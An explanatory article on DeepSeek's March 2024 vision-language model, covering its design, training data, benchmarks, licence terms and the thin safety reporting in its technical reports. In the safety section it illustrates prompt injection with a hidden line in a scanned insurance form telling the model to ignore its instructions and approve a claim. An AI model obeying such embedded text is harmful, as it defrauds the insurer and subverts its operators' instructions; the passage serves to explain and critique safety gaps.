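# DeepSeek-VL: the March 2024 technical report, the open-weight release and what they say about safety

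## What did DeepSeek release in March 2024, and how was the model built?

DeepSeek-VL is a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. A user can ask it about a scanned page or a floor plan, for example. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the model in March 2024 in two sizes, with roughly 1.3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts). It was the company's first vision-language model.

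Most of what outsiders know about DeepSeek-VL comes from the company's own technical report, *DeepSeek-VL* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which describes the design, training data and test results. They posted the report on 8 March 2024 and a revised version on 11 March. The models came out the same day as the revision, according to Ecosyste.ms' *DeepSeek-VL*, an index entry that reproduces the text of DeepSeek's GitHub page. Code for running a demonstration followed on 13 March, and a public demo of the 7B model opened on the hosting site Hugging Face a day later.

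The release consisted of four models, a base and a chat version at each of two sizes. A base model is the product of pretraining, the long phase of training on large amounts of general data. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may extend a question instead of answering it. A chat model is the same model after further training, called fine-tuning, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example prompts paired with the answers the model should give.

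DeepSeek published DeepSeek-VL's trained parameters, or weights, for anyone to download, along with code to run them, but it did not publish the training data. Lu and colleagues call the model open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact. DeepSeek released the weights under its own licence, which permits commercial use.

Lu and colleagues begin the report by arguing that the open vision-language models of the time did well on benchmarks but were disappointing in practical use. They blame too little pretraining, fine-tuning on academic question sets, low image resolution (336 or 448 pixels a side) and a loss of language ability during training on images. Most of DeepSeek-VL's design choices address one of these problems.

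### From image to tokens

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that it handles internally as lists of numbers. To answer questions about a picture, it needs the picture in the same form. DeepSeek-VL therefore has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into numbers, an adaptor that converts those numbers into the form the language model uses, and a language model that processes them alongside the user's text.

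The 7B model has two encoders. SigLIP-L, which learned by matching pictures with their captions, is good at what a picture is about. It has two weaknesses that Lu and colleagues wanted to repair. Encoders of its family sometimes produce nearly the same numbers for images that look plainly different, and at SigLIP-L's resolution of 384 × 384 pixels small print disappears. DeepSeek therefore added SAM-B, an encoder from Meta's Segment Anything project on outlining objects in images, which accepts 1024 × 1024 pixels and retains fine detail. An image then takes the following path:

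1. SAM-B receives the image at 1024 × 1024 pixels and turns it into a grid of 64 × 64 positions with 256 numbers at each (64 × 64 × 256).
2. The adaptor stretches this grid by interpolation to 96 × 96 × 256.
3. Convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring positions, shrink the grid by a factor of four in each direction and lengthen the list at each position. The result is 24 × 24 × 1024.
4. The adaptor flattens the grid into a single row of 24 × 24 = 576 positions, each with 1,024 numbers.
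5. SigLIP-L meanwhile processes a 384 × 384 version of the same image and also delivers 576 positions with 1,024 numbers each. The adaptor joins the two outputs position by position, which gives 576 tokens of 2,048 numbers.

The stretch to 96 makes the two outputs line up, because 96 divided by four is 24, the side length of SigLIP-L's grid. A final layer converts the joined tokens to the language model's input width, and the language model then processes them like text.

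Every image uses 576 tokens, whatever it shows. That makes the compute needed to run the model predictable, but the model handles sequences of only 4,096 tokens, so seven images leave room for 64 tokens of text. The fixed square format also suits long receipts and wide infographics poorly. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) name this as a limitation in *DeepSeek-VL2*, the December 2024 report on the successor model, and replace the two encoders with a single SigLIP encoder that processes an image as up to nine tiles plus a thumbnail.

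The evidence for the two-encoder design is reasonable but thin in places. Lu and colleagues compared encoders in shortened training runs and found that adding a vision-only encoder clearly lowered the training loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. They also tested five adaptor designs for merging the two encoders' outputs, but those results are less decisive. The designs averaged between 54.2 and 55.9 across seven benchmarks, and the best scored 0.4 points higher than the second best.

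The smaller model has none of these high-resolution components, although DeepSeek presents the hybrid encoder in the report's abstract as a feature of DeepSeek-VL in general. On the model card for the 1.3B base model (the page published with a model's weights that describes it and explains its use), DeepSeek lists only SigLIP-L, with an input size of 384 × 384 pixels.

### Three stages of training

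DeepSeek did not start from zero. It took existing encoders and its own text model, DeepSeek-LLM, and trained them to work together. The 7B text model had already gone through about 2 trillion tokens of text and the 1.3B one through about 500 billion. For the 7B vision-language model, the stages looked like this:

| Stage | Parts that change | Parts that stay fixed | Steps | Sequences per step | Tokens per sequence |
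|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptor training | Adaptor | SigLIP-L, SAM-B, language model | 15,000 | 256 | 512 |
| Joint pretraining | Adaptor, language model | SigLIP-L, SAM-B | 42,000 | 2,304 | 4,096 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Adaptor, language model, SigLIP-L | SAM-B | 10,000 | 256 | 4,096 |

Adaptor training took only 15,000 steps of 256 examples, roughly one pass through 1.25 million captioned images and 2.5 million images of document text. Lu and colleagues tried more data at this stage, but it did not help and sometimes made results slightly worse. They attributed this to the adaptor having too few parameters to learn much, so most of the learning had to happen in the language model.

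The engineers ran into their main difficulty during joint pretraining. When they trained the language model on image-text data alone, its image scores rose slowly and its language scores collapsed. Lu and colleagues suspect this happened partly because captions and similar material are much simpler than ordinary prose. They also suspect that the two kinds of data compete, so that new learning overwrites old, which is known as catastrophic forgetting.

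The team's remedy was to keep plain text in the training data. In trials of several mixing ratios on the small model, text data prevented much of the damage and barely reduced performance on image tasks. The team settled on about 70% text and 30% image-text data. In the introduction, Lu and colleagues make the stronger claim that a text share of at least 70% is essential for preserving language ability. The caption of the chart comparing the ratios recommends the reverse, 70% multimodal data and 30% language. This must be a slip, because the running text and the list of training data both put text at 70%.

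Training on 70% text may not be a general requirement. For DeepSeek-VL2, Wu and colleagues used almost exactly the reverse, around 70% image-text data and 30% text, and write that the model kept most of its language capabilities. They give no text-only benchmark to support this, so the effect of the reversal on language ability is unknown. DeepSeek-VL2 also differs in its language model, its data and which parts are trained during pretraining. The safest reading is that 70% text worked for DeepSeek-VL and that DeepSeek did not regard it as a rule nine months later.

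A sudden switch from pure text to a mixture of text and image-text data destabilized the model, so the team began joint pretraining with text only and gradually lowered the share of text to 70%, a method Lu and colleagues call modality warm-up. In their comparison, which used a mixture with 40% text, the warm-up matched or beat training without it on every test shown. The team also filled each batch with either text or image-text data, because images take longer to process and would delay the text examples in a mixed batch. This made training 20% more efficient.

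The engineers tried out ideas on the 1.3B model. Its scores fluctuated during joint pretraining, partly because it often had the right answer to a multiple-choice question but failed to write it in the required form. The engineers switched to comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option, and they mixed a small amount of fine-tuning data into pretraining. The word "base" is therefore slightly imprecise, at least for the small model, which was trained on some instructions and answers before fine-tuning began.

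The settings in the table give an estimate of how much data joint pretraining used. For the 7B model, 42,000 steps of 2,304 sequences make 96.8 million sequences, or about 396 billion tokens at 4,096 tokens each. The same calculation for the 1.3B model (96,000 steps of 1,024 sequences) gives 403 billion. Both results agree with the figure of around 400 billion on DeepSeek's model cards.

The cards call all of these "vision-language tokens", but if the 70% text share counts tokens, only about 119 billion came from image-text data and the rest was ordinary text. By the same calculation, DeepSeek-VL2, with about 800 billion tokens and the reversed ratio, had around 560 billion image-text tokens.

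DeepSeek then used supervised fine-tuning to turn the base models into chat models. At this stage it also trained SigLIP-L, but kept SAM-B frozen because GPU memory was limited. The training loss covered only the answers and special tokens, not the prompts.

Training the 7B model took five days on 512 Nvidia A100 chips (64 machines with eight each), or about 61,000 chip-hours. That figure excludes the earlier training of DeepSeek-LLM, which would have used more compute, and presumably the many experiments on the small model too.

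### What went into the training data

Lu and colleagues break the data for joint pretraining down by category:

| Kind of data | Share | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 70.0% | The corpus used for DeepSeek-LLM |
| Text with images in between | 13.1% | Web pages (MMC4), Wikipedia, WikiHow, in-house PDF and Epub textbooks |
| Captioned images | 11.1% | Three public datasets, among them the Chinese collection TaiSu |
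| Tables and charts | 2.1% | Twelve public datasets |
| Document text recognition | 2.1% | Scientific preprints converted into page images with matching text |
| Text in everyday scenes | 1.2% | Ten public datasets of signs, street views and similar images |
| Web pages and plots with their code | 0.4% | Websight and plots from programmers' notebooks |

This is a fair amount of disclosure for a commercial developer, but it is uneven. The report names datasets for the smallest categories and sometimes gives counts. For the plots, the team went through about 1.46 million notebooks and kept 1.1 million image-code pairs. The report describes the largest category, more than two thirds of the data, in one line that refers the reader to DeepSeek-LLM.

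The breakdown omits the dataset that has since attracted the most attention. Lu and colleagues explain in the running text that they found no large public dataset of English and Chinese documents for text recognition, so they built one. Part of it came from 1.4 million preprints, and another part from 860,000 English and 180,000 Chinese e-books from Anna's Archive, together with millions of school exam questions. The team cleaned the books and rendered them as images paired with their text to train the model to read pages.

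Anna's Archive is a search engine for shadow libraries, which are online collections of free books and papers, often shared without the copyright holders' permission. A person or group using the name Anna launched it in November 2022, days after US authorities seized domains of Z-Library, one of the largest such collections. The site indexes Z-Library, Library Genesis and Sci-Hub, among others. It says it hosts no files, but it links to downloads and distributes whole datasets by torrent. Italy's communications regulator ordered internet providers to block it in January 2024, and a Dutch court did the same in March, the month the DeepSeek-VL report appeared. The operators have also offered AI developers fast access to the full collection in return for money or data.

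Lu and colleagues name the site in passing and give the number of books, a little over a million, but they don't discuss copyright or how DeepSeek obtained the files. It is also unclear how much weight the books had in training, because the breakdown lists only the preprints under document text recognition, and the "in-house" textbooks in another row may overlap with the e-books.

The fine-tuning data was a separate mixture, with 47.9% text-only conversations from DeepSeek-LLM and 35.5% general image conversations. Much of the image conversation data came from public datasets whose answers OpenAI's GPT-4V had written, so DeepSeek-VL learned its conversational style partly from a competitor's model. Tables, charts and web code made up 6.1%. The remaining 10.5% was DeepSeek's own material, which the team organized by type of use.

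### How well it performed

The 7B DeepSeek-VL model was strong for its size and date. It scored 73.2 on MMBench, a broad set of multiple-choice questions about images. GPT-4V, then among the leading commercial models, scored 75.0, and the best open model of similar size in the comparison scored 68.2. The 1.3B model scored 64.6, slightly higher than a competing model with twice as many parameters.

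The gap between the 7B model and GPT-4V was wider on harder tests. On MathVista, which consists of mathematical problems with figures, the 7B model scored 36.1 and GPT-4V scored 47.8. On MMMU, a collection of college-level questions, they scored 36.6 and 56.8. Lu and colleagues suggest that the MathVista gap comes from the size of the underlying language model. That is plausible, since these tests require knowledge and reasoning as much as visual perception, but the team did not train a larger model to check.

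Small differences in such tables deserve some caution. For MMBench, Lu and colleagues had to use the development questions because the download link for the official test was broken. Wu and colleagues later listed GPT-4V at 81 on MMBench and 58.1 on MathVista, well above the March figures. The model version or test settings can evidently change a score by more than the 1.8 points that separated GPT-4V from DeepSeek-VL.

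These scores are now out of date. DeepSeek-VL2 reached 83.1 on MMBench and 62.8 on MathVista by the end of 2024, and as of late 2026 the leading general-purpose models routinely accept images and are far more capable than any model in these comparisons.

The text-only results have aged better, because they bear on what a language model loses when it learns to handle images. Lu and colleagues compared the 7B chat model with the chat version of DeepSeek-LLM:

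| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-LLM 7B | DeepSeek-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Everyday reasoning | 68.5 | 68.4 |
| MMLU | Knowledge across school and university subjects | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| AGIEval | Standardised exams | 19.3 | 27.8 |
| MBPP | Short programming tasks | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics in words | 63.0 | 55.0 |

Most abilities held steady or improved, but the mathematics score fell by eight points despite the 70% text share and the gradual warm-up. Lu and colleagues read the drop as a sign that images and language still compete inside a model of this size, and they expect larger models to be less affected. However, DeepSeek-VL was also fine-tuned on a different data mixture, in which about half the examples involved images, so the drop may have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

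## What does the licence allow and forbid, and can it be enforced?

Two licences cover DeepSeek-VL. The code that runs the model is under the MIT License, which allows almost any use as long as the copyright notice stays attached. The weights are under the DeepSeek Model License, which forbids eleven kinds of use. DeepSeek lists both licences on the model card for the 7B chat model and adds that the whole series "supports commercial use".

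The model card's metadata points to a licence file called LICENSE, but the repository that holds the 7B chat weights contains no such file. A link further down the card leads to the repository of DeepSeek-LLM, the text model on which DeepSeek-VL builds. Version 1.0 of the licence, dated 23 October 2023 (DeepSeek, 2023), still accompanied the company's V3 model in December 2024. DeepSeek-VL came out between those dates, so the same text presumably governs it.

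### What users may do

Clause 2 gives every user a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free and irrevocable copyright licence to copy the model, modify it and distribute the original or modified versions. The licence also grants patent rights, which end if the user sues anyone claiming that the model infringes a patent. Users may host the model as a paid service and need not publish their modified weights. DeepSeek claims no rights in the model's output, but users are accountable for it and may not use it in breach of the licence.

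In return, users take on nearly all the risk. DeepSeek provides the model "as is" and excludes its liability for damages as far as the law allows. In clause 9, it warns that the model may contain personal information and other people's copyrighted works, and that the licence gives users no legal basis for handling either. Users of DeepSeek-VL are therefore responsible for anything the weights retain from the Anna's Archive books.

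### The eleven forbidden uses

The use-based restrictions are in Attachment A, and DeepSeek took most of them from a family of licences called OpenRAIL (RAIL stands for "responsible AI licence"). These licences combine free access to a model with a list of banned uses. BigScience (2022), an open research project on language models, published an early version in May 2022. In August, it adapted that version for AI models in general as the BigScience Open RAIL-M License. Four days later, CompVis published *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), the licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion.

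DeepSeek evidently worked from the Stable Diffusion licence. Its preamble contains a sentence on the benefits of AI to society that appears there and not in the BigScience text, and where CompVis wrote of models for "art and content generation", DeepSeek removed the art. The two lists of restrictions both have eleven lines, and seven are identical:

| Kind | What users may not do | Compared with CreativeML Open RAIL-M |
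|---|---|---|
| Law | Break any applicable national or international law, or infringe the lawful rights and interests of others | Reworded |
| Military | Use the model for military purposes "in any way" | Added |
| Harm to people | Exploit or harm minors, or attempt to | Same |
| Harm to people | Defame, disparage or otherwise harass others | Same |
| Harm to people | Exploit a group's vulnerabilities, such as age or mental characteristics, to distort someone's behaviour in a way likely to cause harm | Same |
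| Content | Generate or spread verifiably false information with the purpose of harming others | Same |
| Content | Generate or spread "inappropriate content subject to applicable regulatory requirements" | Added |
| Personal data | Generate or spread personal information without due authorization or for unreasonable use | Reworded |
| Decisions about people | Make fully automated decisions that harm a person's legal rights, or that create or change binding obligations | Same |
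| Decisions about people | Discriminate against or harm people because of their social behaviour or their known or predicted personal characteristics | Same |
| Decisions about people | Discriminate against people because of legally protected characteristics | Same |

The ban on military use is the broadest of the eleven restrictions. Most of the others describe a harm, but this one covers a whole sector, so an army office that used DeepSeek-VL to read invoices would breach it. The restriction on inappropriate content is the vaguest, because DeepSeek does not name the regulations it means. Chinese content rules are the most natural reading, since Chinese law governs the licence, but "applicable" could also mean the rules of the country where the user is.

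DeepSeek reworded the line on personal data to make it stricter. CompVis and BigScience forbade generating personal information "that can be used to harm an individual", while DeepSeek forbids generating it without authorization, whether or not it could harm anyone. The licence forbids falsehoods only if the user intends to harm someone with them, but its two lines on discrimination also cover uses that have a discriminatory effect without being intended to.

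DeepSeek dropped two of CompVis' restrictions. One forbade giving medical advice and interpreting medical results. The other forbade producing information for the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, for example to predict that someone will commit a crime. The BigScience list has two more restrictions that neither CompVis nor DeepSeek kept, one against impersonating people without their consent (deepfakes are its example) and one against spreading machine-generated content without labelling it as machine-generated.

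None of the eleven restrictions is specific to images, which is unsurprising because the text predates DeepSeek's first vision-language model by more than four months. If a police force fed the model photographs from a street camera and asked it to describe the people in them, only the general restrictions on law, personal data and discrimination would apply. The dropped line on law enforcement would have covered this case directly. The dropped medical line also matters, because people are more likely to ask about scans and skin conditions when a model can read images. DeepSeek writes in the preamble that the model card informs the licence, but the card adds no restrictions.

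### How the restrictions reach later users

Clause 4a requires anyone who distributes the model or its derivatives to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement governing their use, and to notify later users. Clause 5 adds that distributors must require their own users to comply. Distributors may otherwise choose their own terms for modified versions. BigScience likewise explains that the OpenRAIL licences let people redistribute a model under any licence that includes the restrictions.

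"Derivatives" covers modified copies of the weights and also any other model trained on DeepSeek-VL's output to perform similarly, a technique known as distillation. A developer who had DeepSeek-VL answer a million questions about images and trained a new model to imitate those answers would have to apply Attachment A to the new model, even though the two models share no weights. DeepSeek-VL itself learned partly from GPT-4V's answers in this way.

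Suppose a software firm fine-tunes the 7B chat model on scanned insurance claims and sells insurers access to it over the internet. The insurers never receive the weights, but the conditions still apply, because the licence counts a hosted service as distribution. The firm's contract with each insurer must contain:

- the restrictions in Attachment A, as enforceable terms;
- a notice that the model is subject to clause 5 of the DeepSeek Model License;
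- a requirement that the insurer comply with that clause, which also limits use to lawful purposes.

The firm should also supply a copy of the licence. Clause 4b requires this for "recipients of the Model". A customer who only sends forms to a server may or may not count as a recipient, but supplying a copy is easy. If the firm hands over actual model files, it must mark the ones it changed and keep DeepSeek's copyright notices. It owes DeepSeek no fee, can set its own price and can keep its fine-tuned weights secret. It may not use DeepSeek's name or logo to suggest an endorsement.

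An insurer that let the system reject valid claims without human involvement would probably breach the licence's ban on fully automated decisions, so the firm would be wise to add a review step. The firm also could not sell the service to an army.

At least one large company, Tencent, passes the licence on to its customers. Its *开源软件信息* ("open-source software information"), a notice on its financial cloud site last updated in June 2026, reproduces the DeepSeek licence for the V3 model. The notice is not evidence that anyone checks what those customers do with the model.

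### Who could enforce them, and how

The insurance software firm must make the restrictions enforceable, but no clause clearly obliges it to enforce them. *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (Mitchell, 2023) makes this criticism of the 2022 wording, which DeepSeek copied into clauses 4a and 5. Mitchell, a lawyer, also could not tell who has the right to sue. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, a second company improves it and someone uses the improved version to harass people online. The wording leaves unclear whether the victim can sue the harasser, whether BigScience can, or whether the second company has to. It is also unclear whether to "require" users to comply means calling out violators, threatening to sue them or suing them.

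DeepSeek's version is a little clearer in that it names DeepSeek as the other party to the agreement. But it gives people harmed by misuse no express right to act, and DeepSeek's own options are limited.

In clause 7, DeepSeek reserves the right to restrict use that violates the licence, "remotely or otherwise". A developer can do this remotely for a service on its own servers, but downloaded weights work without an internet connection, and DeepSeek has no evident means of switching off a copy on someone else's computer. CompVis' version of the clause also required users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. DeepSeek removed that requirement, so users may keep using the March 2024 weights indefinitely.

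The licence also has no general clause ending it when a user breaks the terms. Only the patent licence has a termination rule, which applies to users who bring patent suits. DeepSeek could argue that the copyright licence is "subject to the terms", so a forbidden use falls outside it and infringes copyright. The user could answer that DeepSeek called the grant irrevocable. Clause 14 gives exclusive jurisdiction over the dispute to the courts in the home district of DeepSeek's Hangzhou company. If the violator had no assets in China, DeepSeek would then have to persuade a foreign court to enforce the judgment.

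### The argument that there is nothing to license

A more basic objection is that copyright may not cover model weights at all. Henderson and Lemley (2025) make this case for American law in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*. American copyright requires a human author, and although engineers choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers that make up the weights. They compare this to prompting an image generator, which in the US Copyright Office's view usually does not make the user the author of the picture. They also argue that weights are functional, closer to a procedure than to expression, and American copyright does not protect procedures.

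Copying the machine-readable form of an ordinary program infringes copyright, even though it too is a long string of numbers that no person wrote by hand. Henderson and Lemley argue that weights are different because a compiler derives the program's numbers from code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights have no human-written original. They also doubt that a developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of training data, because developers mostly collect that data automatically and do not own it.

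Whether copyright covers the weights matters more for an open-weight release than for a hosted service. An ordinary open-source licence works because copying the program would be illegal without it, so a user who breaks the conditions loses the right to copy. Without copyright in the weights, the developer has only a contract, which binds only those who agreed to it. Researchers regularly upload models again under different licences, as Henderson and Lemley note, and someone who downloads such a copy of DeepSeek-VL has made no agreement with DeepSeek. Even a person who downloads the 7B chat weights from DeepSeek's own page could argue that there was no agreement, since the files come without the licence text.

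Enforcement in the United States faces another obstacle, because federal copyright law can override contract claims that are really copyright claims under another name. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on competing with the developer to be most vulnerable to this rule. They expect bans on harmful uses to be less vulnerable because a ban on impersonating people, for example, protects privacy rather than control over copying. Nearly all the restrictions in Attachment A are bans on harmful uses, the more defensible kind.

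It is uncertain how far this applies to DeepSeek-VL, because Chinese law governs its licence and a court in Hangzhou does not have to follow American doctrine on authorship. The problem with contracts and later users depends less on American law and seems the more serious of the two for DeepSeek.

AI developers in general have rarely enforced such terms. In early 2025, Henderson and Lemley found that no developer had sought damages or a court order over them. The only sanctions they found were account suspensions, as when OpenAI banned the developer of a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips. DeepSeek has no account to suspend when someone runs DeepSeek-VL on their own machine.

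Behavioural licence terms can be of some use even if their defenders never win in court. BigScience argues that AI can cause serious harm, from racial discrimination to the misuse of sensitive information, and that a developer who releases a model should keep some basis for acting against such harm. Despite his criticism, Mitchell thinks a credible legal threat can deter people surprisingly well, at least those who read the terms and could be held to account. He also sketches a stronger licence that would require distributors to enforce the restrictions and allow victims to do so. He thinks this could deter more people, but notes that legal terms are not always wise just because they sometimes work. Henderson and Lemley would rather leave the matter to legislation, partly because broad private bans can discourage legitimate research.

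Mitchell seems right about deterrence, but that limits what Attachment A can achieve. The insurance software firm will probably follow the list because it has lawyers, customers and a reputation. An anonymous harasser will not, and a foreign defence ministry has little to fear from a lawsuit in Hangzhou.

### Open source, and the move to the MIT License

The same restrictions make it contentious to call DeepSeek-VL "open-source", as Lu and colleagues do. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, does not accept licences that exclude particular fields of use, so a ban on military use is enough to disqualify a licence. Its separate definition for AI, published in October 2024, also requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, and it requires detailed information about the training data. The ScanCode licence database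 therefore classifies DeepSeek's licence as "source-available". BigScience uses "open" more loosely, to mean free access and the freedom to reuse and redistribute a model as long as the restrictions go with it.

DeepSeek soon began to move away from its own licence. DeepSeek (2024) still included it in the V3 release on 26 December 2024, but on 20 January 2025 DeepSeek (2025) published its reasoning model R1, including the weights, under the MIT License, with the invitation to "Distill & commercialize freely!" In the longer press release, translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*, DeepSeek said it made the change because it had found that non-standard licences could increase the "cognitive burden on developers". The press release did not discuss misuse or whether the licence's restrictions had prevented any.

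The MIT License does not list forbidden uses, so Attachment A does not apply to the models DeepSeek releases under it. DeepSeek did not switch all its models at once. Janus-Pro, which both interprets and generates images, came out a week after R1 and was still under the DeepSeek Model License. A participant in *DeepSeek-R1*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, pointed out that the MIT License alone does not show that R1 meets the Initiative's definition of open source AI.

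In the press release, DeepSeek promised to use the MIT License uniformly across its open-source repositories, which could be read as including the older ones. But the DeepSeek-VL model cards still list the DeepSeek Model License, so a careful user would assume the eleven restrictions still apply to those weights.

DeepSeek's newest models are under the MIT License. In the "Acceptable Use Policy" entry on V4's model card, DeepSeek refers customers of its hosted service to terms of service, and people who download the weights to the MIT License alone. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash, which has built-in image understanding, in September 2026, and the updated weights released in October are also under the MIT License. An army may therefore use this far more capable model without breaching its licence, whereas the licence for the small March 2024 model forbids military use.

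## What does the report say about safety, and does the DeepSeek-VL2 report say more?

Lu and colleagues mention safety in one sentence and one table row of the March 2024 report. Both are part of the use taxonomy, which sorts what people ask vision-language models to do into eight categories. They built the taxonomy from online examples of people testing GPT-4V and Google's Gemini, then used it to choose prompts for their fine-tuning data and to design a test for human evaluation.

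| Category | Some of the tasks in it |
|---|---|
| Recognition | Describing a scene, recognizing people and logos, transcribing handwriting |
| Conversion | Turning a screenshot, chart or formula into code |
| Analysis | Interpreting financial charts, floor plans and medical images |
| Commonsense reasoning | Judging an accident, explaining a joke, predicting behaviour |
| Logical reasoning | Solving problems in geometry, physics or chemistry |
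| Evaluation | Judging whether an image is real or how good it looks |
| Multi-graph | Spotting differences between images, putting images in order |
| Safety | Suggestive questioning, counterfactual questioning, prompt injection |

### The safety row

Lu and colleagues describe each category in a sentence. Their sentence for Safety is circular, since it describes these cases as examining "the model's performance in terms of safety". The report does not define the three labels, so a reader has to infer what they mean.

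Suggestive questioning probably means leading questions, which push the model towards an answer the image does not support. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a man running down a street and ask what he has stolen. A careful model would reply that nothing in the picture indicates a theft. The phrase could also refer to sexual innuendo, but leading questions fit better with the next label.

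A counterfactual question assumes something untrue, for example by asking what colour the cat is in a picture that contains only a dog. The risk is that the model answers as if there were a cat. The label might also cover hypothetical questions ("suppose this bridge collapsed"), which people sometimes use to get a model to answer something it would otherwise refuse.

Prompt injection is the most established of the three terms. An attacker puts instructions into material that someone else will give to the model, hoping the model will obey them. With a vision-language model, the instructions can be inside an image. For example, a claimant could add a faint line of text to a scanned insurance form telling the model to ignore its other instructions and approve the claim. The 7B model's high-resolution encoder plausibly makes it better at reading such a line.

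No label in the taxonomy mentions weapons, self-harm, sexual content or bias. Some sensitive tasks are listed elsewhere in it as ordinary abilities, with "person recognition" next to logo recognition and medical images next to point clouds from sensors. Lu and colleagues do not say whether the model should ever decline such a task, for example when a user asks it to name a stranger in a photograph.

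Lu and colleagues also do not say how much safety data they used. If the in-house data's 10.5% share is a share of examples, it came to about 270,000 of the 2.56 million fine-tuning examples (including repeats). Tens of thousands of these may have been about safety, or only a few dozen. They print no safety prompt or model answer, so it is unclear whether the model learned to refuse, to correct the user or to ignore the injected text.

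DeepSeek did not follow supervised fine-tuning with training on human preferences, a common way to make a model refuse harmful requests. Apart from the in-house data, the most likely source of any caution in the chat model is therefore the text-only conversations from DeepSeek-LLM. Lu and colleagues do not say whether these conversations contain refusals. They cite the DeepSeek-LLM paper for its architecture and data, but not for anything about safety.

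### What the evaluations measured

For the human evaluation, the team wrote 100 questions about images from royalty-free collections and photographs they took themselves. They compared the 7B model's answers with those of GPT-4V and two open models, CogVLM and InternLM-XComposer2-VL. Lu and colleagues write that the questions fall into the same seven categories as the taxonomy, but the taxonomy has eight, and they do not explain the difference. They report that DeepSeek-VL came close to GPT-4V in recognition, conversion and commonsense reasoning, but that all the open models were far behind it in logical reasoning. Their discussion of the results includes no finding about safety.

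Even if Safety was one of the seven categories, the test was too small to show much. A hundred questions in seven categories is about 14 per category. A perfect score on 14 questions would be compatible with a failure rate of nearly one in five, because a model that gives unsafe answers to 19% of such questions would still answer all 14 safely about one time in twenty (0.81 to the power of 14 is roughly 0.05).

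The first version of the report used only human evaluation for this test set. The revised version, three days later, added a comparison judged by GPT-4V. GPT-4V received a question and two models' answers, and chose the better answer or declared a tie. It preferred DeepSeek-VL to the open models in more than 60% of cases on 99 of the test questions. Lu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-VL's performance as comparable to GPT-4V's own.

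This measures preference, which is a poor guide to safety. When one model refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, a judge looking for the better answer might choose either, and the overall percentage would not show which one it chose. GPT-4V may also have favoured DeepSeek-VL's style, which came partly from GPT-4V's answers.

The published number closest to safety is the score on POPE, a hallucination benchmark of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image. Some of the objects are absent. The 7B model scored 88.1 and the 1.3B model 87.6, each the best result in its comparison, although the team lists no POPE score for GPT-4V. Joint pretraining seems to have helped a good deal, since the 1.3B model scored only 82.5 when the engineers skipped that stage.

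Describing objects that aren't there can be dangerous, for instance if a blind user asks whether the stairs have a handrail. POPE also resembles the counterfactual questions in the taxonomy, at least on the simpler reading of that label. But POPE does not test for harmful answers. A model could correctly name every bottle in a photograph of a garden shed and then explain how to make a poison from them.

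In the report's final section, "Conclusion, Limitation, and Future Work", Lu and colleagues describe limitations only in other teams' training methods. They name none for DeepSeek-VL, on safety or otherwise, and announce plans for larger models.

The model card for the 1.3B chat model describes no intended uses, risks or safety tests. It contains a short summary, installation instructions, sample code, the licence terms and an email address for questions. Users could report harmful answers by writing to that address or raising an issue in the code repository, but DeepSeek does not ask for such reports.

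### What DeepSeek-VL2 adds

In the December 2024 report, Wu and colleagues discuss safety in three sentences, all in a passage on storytelling. The passage appears next to two examples of DeepSeek-VL2 turning a set of pictures into a story, one about a trip to Paris and the other, in Chinese, about a mouse on a snowy night.

Wu and colleagues write that they saw no "significant harmful and NSFW output" during internal testing. (NSFW, or "not safe for work", usually means sexual or graphic material.) They attribute this to the text-only DeepSeek Chat model, which is the original source of the ability to write stories and which they consider well aligned on safety.

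This is more than Lu and colleagues reported, but it is of little use to an outsider. Wu and colleagues do not say how many prompts they tried, whether the testers tried to provoke harmful answers, or which of the three model sizes they tested. "Significant" could refer to the number of harmful outputs or to how bad they were. Since the sentence is about storytelling, the testing may not have included other kinds of request, such as a question about chemicals in a photograph. The explanation is also untested, because Wu and colleagues do not compare the text model with DeepSeek-VL2 to show whether safety carried over.

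In the other two sentences, Wu and colleagues point out that real storytelling calls for horror, action and tragic endings, which may conflict with safety requirements, and say they want to look for solutions. For example, if a writer uploads a picture of a cellar and asks for a horror story, a model trained to avoid violence may produce something tame. This is a real problem, but it is the only safety difficulty Wu and colleagues raise, and it concerns a model that is too cautious.

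| | DeepSeek-VL (March 2024) | DeepSeek-VL2 (December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in the fine-tuning data | One of eight in-house categories, amount not given | Not among the kinds of data listed |
| Safety testing | No result reported | Internal testing, without method or numbers |
| Hallucinated objects | 88.1 on POPE (7B model) | No POPE score, but training examples with absent objects |
| Limitations named | None for the model itself | Few images per chat, blurry images and unfamiliar objects, reasoning |
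| Licence for the weights | DeepSeek Model License | DeepSeek Model License |

The later report is less informative about safety data. Wu and colleagues list nine kinds of fine-tuning data, from charts to textbook questions, and none of them is about safety. They may still have used safety data, perhaps among the text-only conversations, but Lu and colleagues named it explicitly. The filtering that Wu and colleagues describe used a text model to score image captions "simply based on their writing quality", so a fluent caption for a disturbing image would have passed.

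DeepSeek-VL2 had abilities that made safety more relevant. It can locate objects in an image, and Wu and colleagues note that it recognizes certain celebrities. They also see a role for it in agents that operate computers and phones. Recognizing faces raises privacy questions. An agent that reads a screen is an obvious target for prompt injection, because a hidden instruction could make it press a button rather than just give a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues discuss neither privacy nor prompt injection, even though prompt injection was in the taxonomy nine months earlier.

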